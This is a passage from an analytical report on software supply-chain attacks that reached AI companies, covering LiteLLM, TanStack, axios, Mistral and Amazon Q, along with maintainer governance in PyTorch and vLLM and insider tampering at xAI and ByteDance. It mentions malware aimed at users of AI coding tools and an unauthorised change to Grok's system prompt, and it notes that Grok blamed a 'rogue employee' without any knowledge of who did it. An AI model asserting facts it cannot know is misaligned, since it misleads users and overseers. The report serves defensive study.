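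Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, blocking further downloads. NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates the discovery by a company called FutureSearch to 11:48. If the 40-minute figure is right, that was half an hour after the quarantine, which is possible because FutureSearch could have installed its copy earlier. The advice to users in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) cautiously covers installations from 10:39 until 16:00. The security company SOCRadar says that an analysis from August 2026 puts the start of the exposure earlier still. For the PyPI quarantine alone, the evidence supports a range of 40 minutes to three hours.

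The attackers' malware had a bug that crashed the computers it ran on, which exposed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that nobody would have noticed otherwise.

An attacker compromised LiteLLM again in October. The project's own report, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces the attack to 27 May, when a settings file went into a public repository by mistake. The file contained the master key to a system that LiteLLM used for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the system and took a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of every repository there. The attacker then took tokens from two engineers with maintainer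 rights.

Eleven days later the attacker tried to change the repository that handles LiteLLM's releases. Few people could approve changes to it, and the attacker could not get the approval needed for a merge. But the attacker also had the owner's token, and used it to override the review requirement.

Publishing normally required another approval, from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier in the week to speed up releases, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Wang notes that an intruder with an owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway. A two-person rule gives little protection when one person can control both accounts, or when a single account can turn the rule off.

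The malicious version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, and a researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Wang says LiteLLM's team learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked it at 13:23, an hour and 44 minutes after it appeared. LiteLLM had also distributed the malicious version as container images (ready-to-run copies of the program), which stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

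TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of these packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the report that Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote that day. In the morning, the attacker had opened a pull request with an ordinary-looking title and closed it 42 minutes later. No maintainer approved or merged it, but the project's automated checks processed it. This let the attacker misuse the release pipeline's permission to publish when a maintainer merged two unrelated changes that evening.

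The attacker stole none of the maintainers' npm credentials. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* that the packages came through TanStack's real pipeline with valid provenance attestations, and that the malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers.

Linsley writes that an outside researcher detected the malicious versions within 20 minutes, but the timeline in the same report puts the researcher's public warning at about 19:50, half an hour after the first batch. TanStack had no alerts of its own. It also couldn't unpublish most of the versions, because npm doesn't allow that for packages that others depend on, so people could keep installing them until npm's staff stepped in. Linsley considers the project lucky because the malware broke TanStack's tests, which drew attention to it. Linsley thinks a more careful attacker might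 have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### Comparing the routes

In the table below, preparation is the time from the attacker's first known step to the first malicious release. Time to discovery runs from that release to the first known warning from an outsider.

| Case | Preparation | Person deceived | Authority gained | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils, 2024 (reference) | About 2 years 4 months | Lasse Collin, maintainer | Commit rights and the right to publish releases | Nearly five weeks |
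| axios, March 2026 | About two weeks | Jason Saayman, lead maintainer | Control of his npm and GitHub accounts | About 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Not reported | None reported | Credentials for publishing on PyPI | About 40 to 70 minutes; accounts differ |
| TanStack, May 2026 | About a day | None | Use of the pipeline's right to publish | About 30 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 11 days, with a key exposed since May | None reported | An owner's control of all repositories | 27 minutes |

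Of these attackers, only Tan gained standing in a project and then won approval for changes. The axios compromise and the March attack on LiteLLM both started at the third step, release, with credentials that already allowed publishing. TanStack's attacker submitted a proposal but didn't need a response to it. LiteLLM's attacker in October asked for approval, didn't get it and went ahead anyway.

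The attackers prepared in different ways, but the decisive code never went through ordinary review in the project's main repository. In xz, too, Tan added the last part only to the release archives. All five attackers reached users by controlling what the project published.

### Why an attacker might choose speed or patience

An attacker's choice of method depends largely on how long the malicious code needs to run unnoticed. Malware that copies passwords and tokens can finish within seconds of installation, so an hour on a busy registry may be enough. Martin reports that in the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services and leave the owners with the bill. Removing a package from a registry doesn't recover what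 the malware has already copied, so victims have to replace every exposed credential before someone uses it. LiteLLM's unrevoked key shows how easily an organisation can miss one.

Attackers have established ways to make money from these attacks. Vanderlee and Carrera found that a group known as TeamPCP sold stolen data directly or worked with ransomware and extortion groups. Investigators have linked TeamPCP to the March attack on LiteLLM, and Paganini also holds it responsible for the TanStack attack. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes a resulting ransom incident at the company, which makes monitoring software. Attackers who move quickly still risk prosecution. Australian police have charged two men whom they allege to be members of TeamPCP.

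A fast attack is also easy to repeat. If only one in twenty maintainers fell for a two-week approach like the one to Saayman, an attacker working on one person at a time would need about 40 weeks for a success, a third of the time Tan spent before the first backdoored release. In practice, attackers approach several people at once, and they lost little when Collina didn't fall for the message. Tan, by contrast, had put more than two years into one project, and the systemd developers nearly made all of that work worthless with a routine change.

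Patience makes sense for an attacker who wants lasting access to selected targets, as whoever ran the Jia Tan persona apparently did. The xz backdoor would have been most useful after the major Linux distributions had included it in their stable releases, where it could have stayed for years. Malware that steals from everyone who installs a package would have alerted defenders long before then. An intelligence service interested in a few well-protected organisations might accept the effort and the risk.

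Attackers can stay hidden for months without earning anyone's trust. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a compromise of the servers that delivered updates for Notepad++, a text editor, which lasted from June to December 2025. The attacker apparently avoided detection by being selective about victims, and Google saw affected organisations in only two countries. Vanderlee and Carrera find that attacks on open-source packages usually take less planning than attacks on a vendor's own software or updates, and that defenders tend to find them sooner. But bugs in the attackers' malware helped to expose the March LiteLLM and TanStack releases, much as a slow login exposed xz. Attackers who test their malware better could use the same quick routes and remain undetected for longer.

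### How far xz represents recent attacks

The available counts do not show how often attacks begin with earned trust, a deceived maintainer or a stolen key. Vanderlee and Carrera cite OpenSSF figures in which the number of malicious open-source packages identified rose by 1,444% between 2024 and 2025. These figures count packages regardless of the attacker's route, so TanStack alone would contribute 42 and xz only one, though xz took far more work and could have done more damage. Some of the increase may also come from better detection, but the figures are still good evidence that malicious packages are a growing problem.

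In 2026 attackers compromised axios, TanStack, bee-js, the OVHcloud tool and, twice, LiteLLM. All six attacks relied on a deceived maintainer, compromised credentials or misused automation, and none on a false contributor who had worked up to a position of authority. Six publicised incidents are not a random sample, and infiltrations are harder to confirm, so the difference in frequency is probably smaller than these cases suggest. Still, defenders have seen these routes most often this year.

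To guard against another Jia Tan, an AI developer might check newcomers' identities, look for sockpuppets and wait longer before granting commit rights. Saayman would have passed these checks because he was who he said he was. The developer therefore also needs to plan for an intruder on a senior engineer's laptop. It needs to find out which automated tools can read its publishing credentials, whether a stranger's pull request can affect its release pipeline before anyone approves it, and whether one maintainer has enough authority to shut out another.

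## How compromised packages reached AI companies

On 31 March 2026, while the malicious versions of axios were available on npm, OpenAI downloaded and ran one in an automated job that signed its Mac applications. Signing attaches a digital mark, made with a certificate that only the developer should control, so that a Mac can confirm which company a program came from.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, reports that the job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex. The job also had access to the material OpenAI uses for notarization, in which Apple checks Mac software before people install it. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably didn't take the certificate, mainly because of when it ran and when the job loaded the certificate. That timing sounds more like luck than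 design, although OpenAI also cites unnamed mitigating factors.

OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, switched to a new certificate and worked with Apple to stop anyone from notarizing new software with the old one. It found no unexpected notarizations among those already made with the old certificate, and no unauthorized changes in its published apps. OpenAI gave Mac users four weeks, until 8 May, to update because revoking the certificate at once could have made Macs block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps.

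A thief with the certificate could have made malicious software look like OpenAI's, but could not have put it on OpenAI's website or into its automatic updates. The thief would still have had to persuade people to install it, perhaps from a link in an email. Even so, the malware had reached an unusually sensitive place, because the job that downloaded axios was part of the pipeline OpenAI uses to release software to its own users.

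OpenAI blames a configuration mistake. The job identified one of its components by a floating tag, a label that can later point to newer code, instead of an exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, a setting that makes a package manager ignore versions published too recently. npm removed the malicious versions within three hours, so a minimum age of one day would have kept them out.

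### Two employee devices, six weeks later

On 11 May the malware in TanStack's packages reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the attackers gained unauthorised access to some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could use. They took "limited credential material" from those repositories. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had taken other information or code, used the credentials or come back later.

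The affected repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS and iOS apps and, according to a later passage of the same notice, its Android app. OpenAI isolated the two computers, ended user sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also replaced its signing certificates again, only a few weeks after adopting a new Mac certificate because of the axios compromise, and gave Mac users a second deadline for updating, 12 June.

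The second incident went further than the first. In March, the malware ran inside one automated signing job and probably did not obtain the certificate. In May, it ran on ordinary work computers whose owners had access to several repositories, and it stole credentials.

OpenAI says it was affected a second time because two employees' computers did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the download. After the axios compromise, it had sped up the introduction of several controls, including better protection for the credentials in its build pipeline, a minimum age for new packages, and software to check the provenance of packages, but it was still introducing them in phases.

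This explanation is plausible, and fairly credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI. Outsiders noticed the malicious TanStack versions within about half an hour, so a minimum age for packages would have blocked them. A provenance check might well not have, because TanStack's real pipeline had published the packages with valid attestations. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of its computers had the new settings on 11 May. The attackers may have happened to reach two of the few computers still without them. Or the company may still have been largely exposed six weeks after the axios compromise, and lucky that only two employees downloaded the packages before TanStack's users raised the alarm.

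### From LiteLLM to a supplier of training data

The March compromise of LiteLLM reached Mercor, a supplier to large AI developers. Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce material for training AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. At the start of April, Mercor confirmed a security breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

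Mercor confirmed little else, saying only that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating. Most other claims about the breach come from Lapsus$, an extortion group that said it had Mercor's data. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the group claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan gives a figure of up to four terabytes. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer either reporter's questions about the group's claims.

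The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses court filings and the hackers' claims to break down the allegedly stolen data into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, and one of Mercor's alleged victims filed a class action on 1 April. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and a complaint filed within days of a breach is still only an allegation. The samples make it likely that someone took a lot of data, but they don't establish how much.

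It is unclear how Lapsus$ got Mercor's data. Security researchers think TeamPCP, the suspected LiteLLM attacker, had begun working with Lapsus$ at about that time. The simplest account is that the malware in LiteLLM stole credentials from Mercor and TeamPCP passed them to Lapsus$, which used them to get in. Mercor links the breach to LiteLLM, which supports the first step, but nobody has published evidence that TeamPCP gave Lapsus$ the credentials.

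The breach also worried AI developers because Mercor works for several competitors at once and knows something of what each asks its specialists to do. According to The Next Web, which cites reporting by Wired, the breach may have exposed how these companies select data, what instructions they give the people who label it, and how they plan their training. A rival could learn more from that than from a copy of one dataset. Reports that customers' datasets and secret projects were compromised are unconfirmed, according to Nolan.

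Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely but made no public statement about it. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly as of 4 April. These responses don't show the extent of the damage. A company might pause work because it knows it lost something important or because it doesn't yet know whether it did.

These developers could have been exposed in this way without installing LiteLLM. Checking every package on their own machines would not have protected any plans stored on Mercor's. The reports concern information that left Mercor, and none describes an attacker changing the training data that Mercor delivered, which would be a form of data poisoning.

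### AI companies that passed on altered code

OpenAI reported that attackers stole credentials but did not alter its software. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, was also hit in the same May campaign. In *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the company reports that a developer's device was affected and that a worm, a program that spreads itself, then led to malicious versions of Mistral's software development kits (SDKs), the packages customers use to connect their programs to its models.

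The first malicious Mistral packages appeared on npm between 22:00 and 23:00 UTC on 11 May, about three hours after TanStack's. Mistral had itself downloaded a compromised package earlier that evening. Nine malicious versions on npm and one on PyPI each stayed up for roughly three hours. The npm versions failed because they relied on a missing file, but the PyPI version stole credentials on Linux machines.

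According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026), a list of known problems in the package, the project's repository contains no commit, version tag or release run matching the malicious PyPI version, so the code never went through Mistral's reviewers.

The attackers also entered Mistral's code management system, and TeamPCP offered what it said were 450 of the company's repositories for no more than $25,000. The group described them as about five gigabytes of source code, including code for training, fine-tuning and testing models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes Mistral as saying that the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were not compromised. Both accounts could be true, because a company of Mistral's size could easily have hundreds of non-core repositories.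 Neither statement shows whether the stolen code would be useful to a competitor.

In June, a worm called Miasma planted malware in Microsoft's public code repositories. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, disabled 73 of them, as The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reported. The malware was designed to steal credentials from programmers who opened the code in AI coding tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, according to researchers cited in 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. Most of the repositories that The Hacker News (2026) lists have little to do with AI, such as documentation for Windows drivers and several versions of a tool for managing long-running tasks, but one is named for fine-tuning language models.

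The attackers had apparently prepared for this in May, when they used stolen Microsoft credentials to publish malicious Python packages. Microsoft removed the packages but seems not to have replaced the credentials, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026). LiteLLM made the same kind of mistake with its master key, and both companies were harmed later as a result.

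An earlier attack on an AI library shows how hard it can be to clean up a compromised pipeline. Ultralytics publishes YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images, and a Python package for using them. In December 2024, attackers compromised the project's automated GitHub workflows and then its PyPI publishing credentials. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) identifies four malicious versions of the package. ReversingLabs, a software security company, found that the attackers had added the malicious code during the build, after review.

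The maintainers misjudged where the problem was, and the supposedly safe version they released on 5 December contained the same malware because the same compromised process had built it. They released a clean version later that day, but two more malicious ones appeared on 7 December. People who followed the advice to update promptly were worse off than those who did nothing. The company didn't mention the attack when it announced its next release, and it still hadn't published an advisory when TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* appeared.

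Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malware used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. They estimate that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours in total. The attackers altered the software around the YOLO model, although headlines described the model itself as compromised. They had no need to change how the model recognises images to mine cryptocurrency.

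### Stolen credentials, altered code and altered models

In several of these cases, theft led to alteration. Attackers who had infected a Mistral developer's device were publishing under Mistral's name within hours. Credentials stolen from Microsoft led to altered repositories about a month later. OpenAI reports that attackers took only credentials, but how reassuring that is depends on how quickly and completely it replaced them. Its notice describes a thorough replacement, and nobody has reported malicious software signed with its certificates.

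None of the disclosures reports an altered AI model, but the evidence about models is thinner than the evidence about apps. After both incidents, OpenAI said it had checked its published software for unauthorised changes. It didn't mention a similar check of its models or training data, though it found no evidence that attackers had compromised its intellectual property, which presumably includes both. Mistral ruled out a compromise of its research and testing environments but didn't describe how it investigated.

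There are also practical reasons to think the attackers did not alter the models. The malware in these campaigns collected passwords, keys and tokens, which the thieves sold or used to publish more malware. Changing a model's behaviour would have required further access to the systems where the developer trains or stores the model, and some idea of what to change. In most cases, the attackers had at most a few days before the victims began replacing credentials. A more patient intruder who used a stolen credential quietly could have done more, and published accounts would be less likely to mention it because the company might not know about the intrusion.

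### Relying on the companies' own accounts

Almost all inside information about these incidents comes from the affected companies. They had access to the logs, but they also had customers, investors and courts to consider. OpenAI hired a forensics firm after both attacks, but its notices did not name the firm or include its detailed findings. Grafana Labs, which the TanStack campaign also reached, finished its own investigation and then hired Mandiant, an incident response company, for a separate audit, and named it publicly.

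A company can also report "no evidence" after either a thorough search or a cursory one. Finding nothing means more when the company keeps detailed records, because a company with poor records may find nothing regardless of what happened. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, asks what evidence an organisation that uses an AI system should keep when its supplier has been attacked. A customer who has saved only the supplier's notice has little to check it against.

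The bigger difficulty is that companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI had to explain itself to Mac users because it needed them to install new apps. Mistral had to warn customers that they might have installed malware from its packages. A company that lost a few credentials on an engineer's laptop and quietly replaced them would have had no such reason to go public. Martin reported that, five days after the October attack on LiteLLM, no organisation had confirmed a breach linked to the malicious release. Some of the release's many downloads were surely harmless, but it is hard to believe that all were. The known cases are therefore probably a small part of the total, and other AI developers' absence from the list is weak evidence that the same packages didn't reach them.

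The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became public on the same day as the axios attack, but the leak doesn't belong among the dependency attacks. According to Runtime's *When supply-chain attacks meet coding agents, look out*, Anthropic said that an employee had included the code in an npm release by mistake and called the leak "human error, not a security breach".

### Chosen targets and chance victims

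No public evidence suggests that the people who compromised axios were targeting OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes OpenAI as one of many organisations affected. TanStack's website packages weren't specific to AI either, and they were only part of the May campaign. The campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM, which was unaffected this time because it doesn't use Mistral's SDK. OpenAI also sees the campaign as part of a shift towards attacking shared software instead of any single company.

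It is harder to tell whether the attackers who compromised LiteLLM were targeting AI companies. Its users all work with AI models, so a malicious version will reach AI companies more often than a malicious date library would. But LiteLLM is widely used, with about 97 million downloads a month, and the attackers reached it through Trivy, which has no particular link to AI. The Next Web reports that the Trivy attack also led to a breach at the European Commission. The attackers seem to have wanted as many credentials as they could get, and LiteLLM was a good source because it handles keys for many AI services.

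Even Microsoft's worm, which used AI coding tools, doesn't look like an attack on AI developers. So many programmers now use these tools that malware designed for them can reach almost any kind of company. The theft of at least 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub in May doesn't look like an attack on AI developers either. CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories* reported that a developer at GitHub had used a malicious add-on for a code editor. TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the theft.

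However, attackers can start broadly and become selective later, by looking through credentials from thousands of organisations to find the organisations worth pursuing. They may have chosen Mercor this way because it held personal data and the confidential plans of several rich customers. Nolan compares the LiteLLM attack with one in 2023, in which a ransomware gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, to breach hundreds of organisations and then spent months extorting them. An AI developer reached by chance can therefore still become a target, because its name and data make it more valuable than most other victims.

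The outcomes so far are less reassuring about targeted attacks. General-purpose malware probably failed to steal OpenAI's signing certificate because it ran at the wrong moment in one job. An attacker who had studied that job beforehand, as whoever ran the Jia Tan persona studied the path from xz to OpenSSH, would have been less likely to get the timing wrong.

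## Who can change an AI developer's code

The easiest way for an attacker to study OpenAI's signing job before attacking it would be to work at OpenAI. Tan reached the equivalent position at xz by doing useful work, and nobody asked for proof of identity. Whether the same approach would work on an AI developer depends on whether the developer's code is public and, if so, whom it allows to make changes.

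| | Volunteer project, such as xz | Public AI project that takes outside changes | An AI company's private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | Anyone | Anyone | Employees and contractors |
| Who may approve it | A maintainer, sometimes the only one | One of a group of maintainers | Colleagues, under the company's own rules |
| How people establish identity | A record of work under an account name | A record of work, and often a known employer | Hiring checks, payroll and a contract |
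| What an abuser risks | Losing a false identity and the work behind it | The same, plus a job and reputation if the name is real | Dismissal, a lawsuit and prosecution |

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion of this contrast among 12 people from six US government agencies. Some participants pointed out that customers of proprietary software know the vendor but can't see how the product was made, while users of open-source software can follow its development in detail without knowing who did the work. Tan took advantage of that anonymity. A malicious employee would instead benefit from company code being private, because an outsider like Freund could not compare a suspicious release with the repository.

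### How PyTorch and vLLM choose maintainers

PyTorch is a library for building and training AI models, and vLLM is a program for running finished language models. Both projects accept pull requests from strangers and publish rules for how a contributor can become a maintainer.

PyTorch's governance document divides the code into modules, each with its own maintainers. A group of core maintainers oversees the modules and can veto their decisions, and a lead core maintainer settles disputes within that group. Anyone who contributes enough can become a maintainer with write access. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and the project reserves no seats for companies, so that nobody can buy influence over technical decisions.

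PyTorch's announcement of two new core maintainers lists all seven with their employers. Five worked at Meta, and the other two worked at the chip company NVIDIA and at Fireworks.ai, which runs AI models for customers. Their employers have presumably checked who they are, which nobody had done for Tan. But according to the announcement, core membership "survives employment". If Meta dismissed a core maintainer for misconduct, that person would keep their authority over PyTorch until the project removed them.

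Anyone in the community can propose a removal, and the core maintainers then gather information and decide. The governance document has no faster procedure for a suspected attacker, but the core maintainers administer PyTorch's GitHub organisation, so they could presumably suspend an account immediately.

Each module has its own conditions for new maintainers. In May, PyTorch (2026) published rules for its build and testing module that require a candidate to have made six commits to that part of the code, including one in the past six months. Someone then opens a pull request to add the candidate, which stays open for at least two business days. Votes in favor must outnumber votes against by three, and any current maintainer can block the appointment by objecting. PyTorch (2026) listed five active maintainers for this module in its June update.

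Six commits is a low bar for work on the build system, where Tan hid the decisive part of the xz backdoor. A participant at the industry meeting described by Lin and colleagues said that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots." The vote is the stronger protection, because a candidate here needs the support of three maintainers and must not worry the other two, while Tan had to persuade only Collin, who was on his own and short of time. Pressure from fake users would also be less effective against five people who can discuss it with each other.

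The protection weakens once a maintainer has been appointed. Under PyTorch's general rules, an ordinary change needs approval from only one module maintainer or core maintainer before it can be merged. A dishonest maintainer could therefore approve a change from an accomplice, much as Tan merged a change from the Hans Jansen account. PyTorch expects experts in the affected area to review changes, and they can have a bad one reverted, but some areas have far fewer experts than others. The June list has nine active maintainers for distributed training, in which many computers train one model together, and one for linear algebra. The core maintainers can also review changes to linear algebra, but they also oversee the rest of the project.

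PyTorch once had a much stricter barrier. According to an old answer in its governance document, only employees of Facebook (now Meta) could trigger the last step of a commit, because it ran on the company's own systems. The project wanted to let others do this too, and the 2026 rules for the build module don't mention employers. Opening up the project made it less dependent on one company, but also removed the check that Facebook's hiring process had provided.

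vLLM's *Governance Process* describes a slower and more demanding process. A committer (someone with commit rights) nominates a candidate on a private mailing list. The committers discuss the nomination and vote, then allow two weeks for objections. There is no fixed quota, but past candidates had submitted about 30 substantial pull requests and reviewed about ten from other people. Successful candidates have typically also done something larger, such as writing a design that shaped the project or maintaining one of its subsystems for a long time.

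This kind of record is hard to fake, but an attacker can build one through real work, as Tan mostly did on xz. The requirements should still put off most criminals, because someone who can redesign part of vLLM could earn a high salary doing it honestly. They would matter less to an intelligence service, which could pay an engineer to do the work.

vLLM also discourages an easier way of becoming known. Its rules ask contributors to avoid pull requests that fix a single typo or a small point of style, and to bundle such corrections together. Open Source Guides recommends exactly these contributions to newcomers, and Tan began with a settings file for text editors. The vLLM rule appears among its guidelines on AI-assisted work and is probably there to save reviewers' time, but it also means that a new account has to do something useful before anyone takes notice.

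Neither project's governance document mentions checking a maintainer's identity. PyTorch lists its maintainers by name and GitHub account. vLLM's *Committers* lists 46 active committers by account name and area of work, and some of those names reveal nothing about the person. Many of the committers surely know each other from weekly meetings or work, and several maintain support for a particular company's chips or models, which suggests that an employer could vouch for them. These are good reasons to trust most of the people on the list, but weaker evidence about a capable newcomer whom nobody has met.

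Hamer and colleagues report that some organisations have started checking the identities of all the maintainers whose open-source software they use. Other participants in the meeting they describe objected that identity is the antithesis of open source, where people judge contributors by reputation. A project that demanded passports would lose some honest volunteers, and the North Korean cases below suggest that some impostors would still get in.

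All 46 committers can write to the vLLM repository, whatever their area. A pull request needs approval from at least one committer, and the owner of the affected code should normally review it too. But five lead maintainers can merge trivial changes and urgent fixes directly. They can also override a failed automated check if they judge the failure unrelated to the change. A busy project needs these exceptions, but they make the five accounts especially valuable to an attacker who can take one over, as happened to Saayman's account at axios.

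### Public code under a company's control

A company can publish its code without letting outsiders change it, as OpenAI does with the command-line version of Codex. OpenAI's *Contributing* explains that outside pull requests often deal with low-priority problems, and that reviewing them can take longer than writing a fix. It doesn't give security as a reason, but the rule still means that nobody can start out on Codex as an outside contributor, the way Tan did on xz.

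Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent tool, is more open. Its *How to contribute* invites outsiders to choose an issue, change a copy of the code and open a pull request, although the maintainers reserve some issues for themselves. Google gets free help, but its reviewers have to read code from people they don't know.

Restricting who can review code does not help if an outsider can write to the repository without review. In July 2025, an attacker did so through the public repository of an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension runs Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's automated build used a GitHub token with more permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code directly to the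 repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

The malicious code reached users but failed to run because it contained a syntax error. AWS therefore concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to stop using 1.84.0, including modified copies, because it still contained the malicious code.

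This attacker completed four of the five steps without a job at Amazon or a record of useful contributions. AWS's bulletin does not mention anyone approving the change. Amazon had presumably checked the identities of the engineers who worked on the extension, but a token gives the same access to anyone who uses it.

In January 2026, AWS (2026) reported that security researchers had demonstrated a misconfiguration in the automated builds of some of its other public repositories, and that it had fixed the problem. It then audited all its open-source repositories and their logs, and found that nobody else had exploited the misconfiguration. This result is reassuring because AWS keeps good records. But AWS has far more security staff than most AI developers, and it still needed outside researchers to point out the weakness.

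### Employees who changed what they should not have

At a company with private code, the nearest counterpart to an infiltrating contributor is an employee or contractor. Two AI companies have publicly blamed insiders, or probable insiders, for unauthorised changes to their systems.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification made to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message, so a change to it affects every answer at once, without any new training.

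xAI admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised extra checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. This wording implies that an employee made the change. But xAI did not name anyone or explain how the person got around the review. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, which is no evidence at all, since a chatbot has no independent knowledge of who edited its instructions.

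Outsiders had no way to check xAI's account. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports the company's assurance that it had investigated thoroughly and reversed the change. A company in this position would rather blame one person's misconduct than a decision by its management. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, someone bypassed the company's controls twice in about three months, and whatever xAI did after the first incident was not enough.

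Users noticed the change within a day because it made Grok behave so strangely. A subtler instruction, such as one to recommend a particular product slightly more often, could have stayed in place much longer. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that outsiders can comment on changes. They may notice instructions that employees missed, but they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok uses, much as users of xz had to trust that its released archives matched the public source code.

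The other company is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern in August 2024. In a statement quoted in the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, it accused the intern of "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. It also said the intern had worked in advertising technology, not in its AI Lab, that its commercial models were unaffected, and that social media reports exaggerated the damage.

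ByteDance then sued the intern. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with a research project's code in June and July because they were unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that Chinese companies often sue employees, but rarely sue an intern or ask for so much.

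These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and ByteDance had reasons both to play down the harm to its products and to stress the harm to its research. Both claims could be true, because training experiments use expensive computers, and a few ruined weeks could cost a great deal without affecting any product. If the allegations are true, this incident came closer to the model itself than any of the package attacks, because the intern interfered with training, while the malware in axios and TanStack targeted credentials.

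The case also shows how quickly a job can give someone access. Tan worked on xz for 14 months before merging changes directly, while at ByteDance even an intern could allegedly disrupt a training project over two months. Knowing the intern's identity did not help ByteDance prevent this, but it let the company dismiss the intern and go to court, neither of which anyone has been able to do with Tan.

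ByteDance describes a grievance that arose at work, and neither company has suggested that the person responsible joined under a false name or planned the act before being hired. A background check at hiring is unlikely to reveal a grievance that develops later, so companies have to deal with this risk by limiting what one person can change alone.

### Workers hired under false identities

Governments have documented many cases of people getting programming jobs under false names. North Korea sends IT workers after remote jobs at foreign companies, and their salaries help to fund its weapons programmes. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a multi-year operation that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies and brought in over $5 million.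 In April 2026, a court sentenced two US nationals to 108 and 92 months in prison for helping to run it, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026).

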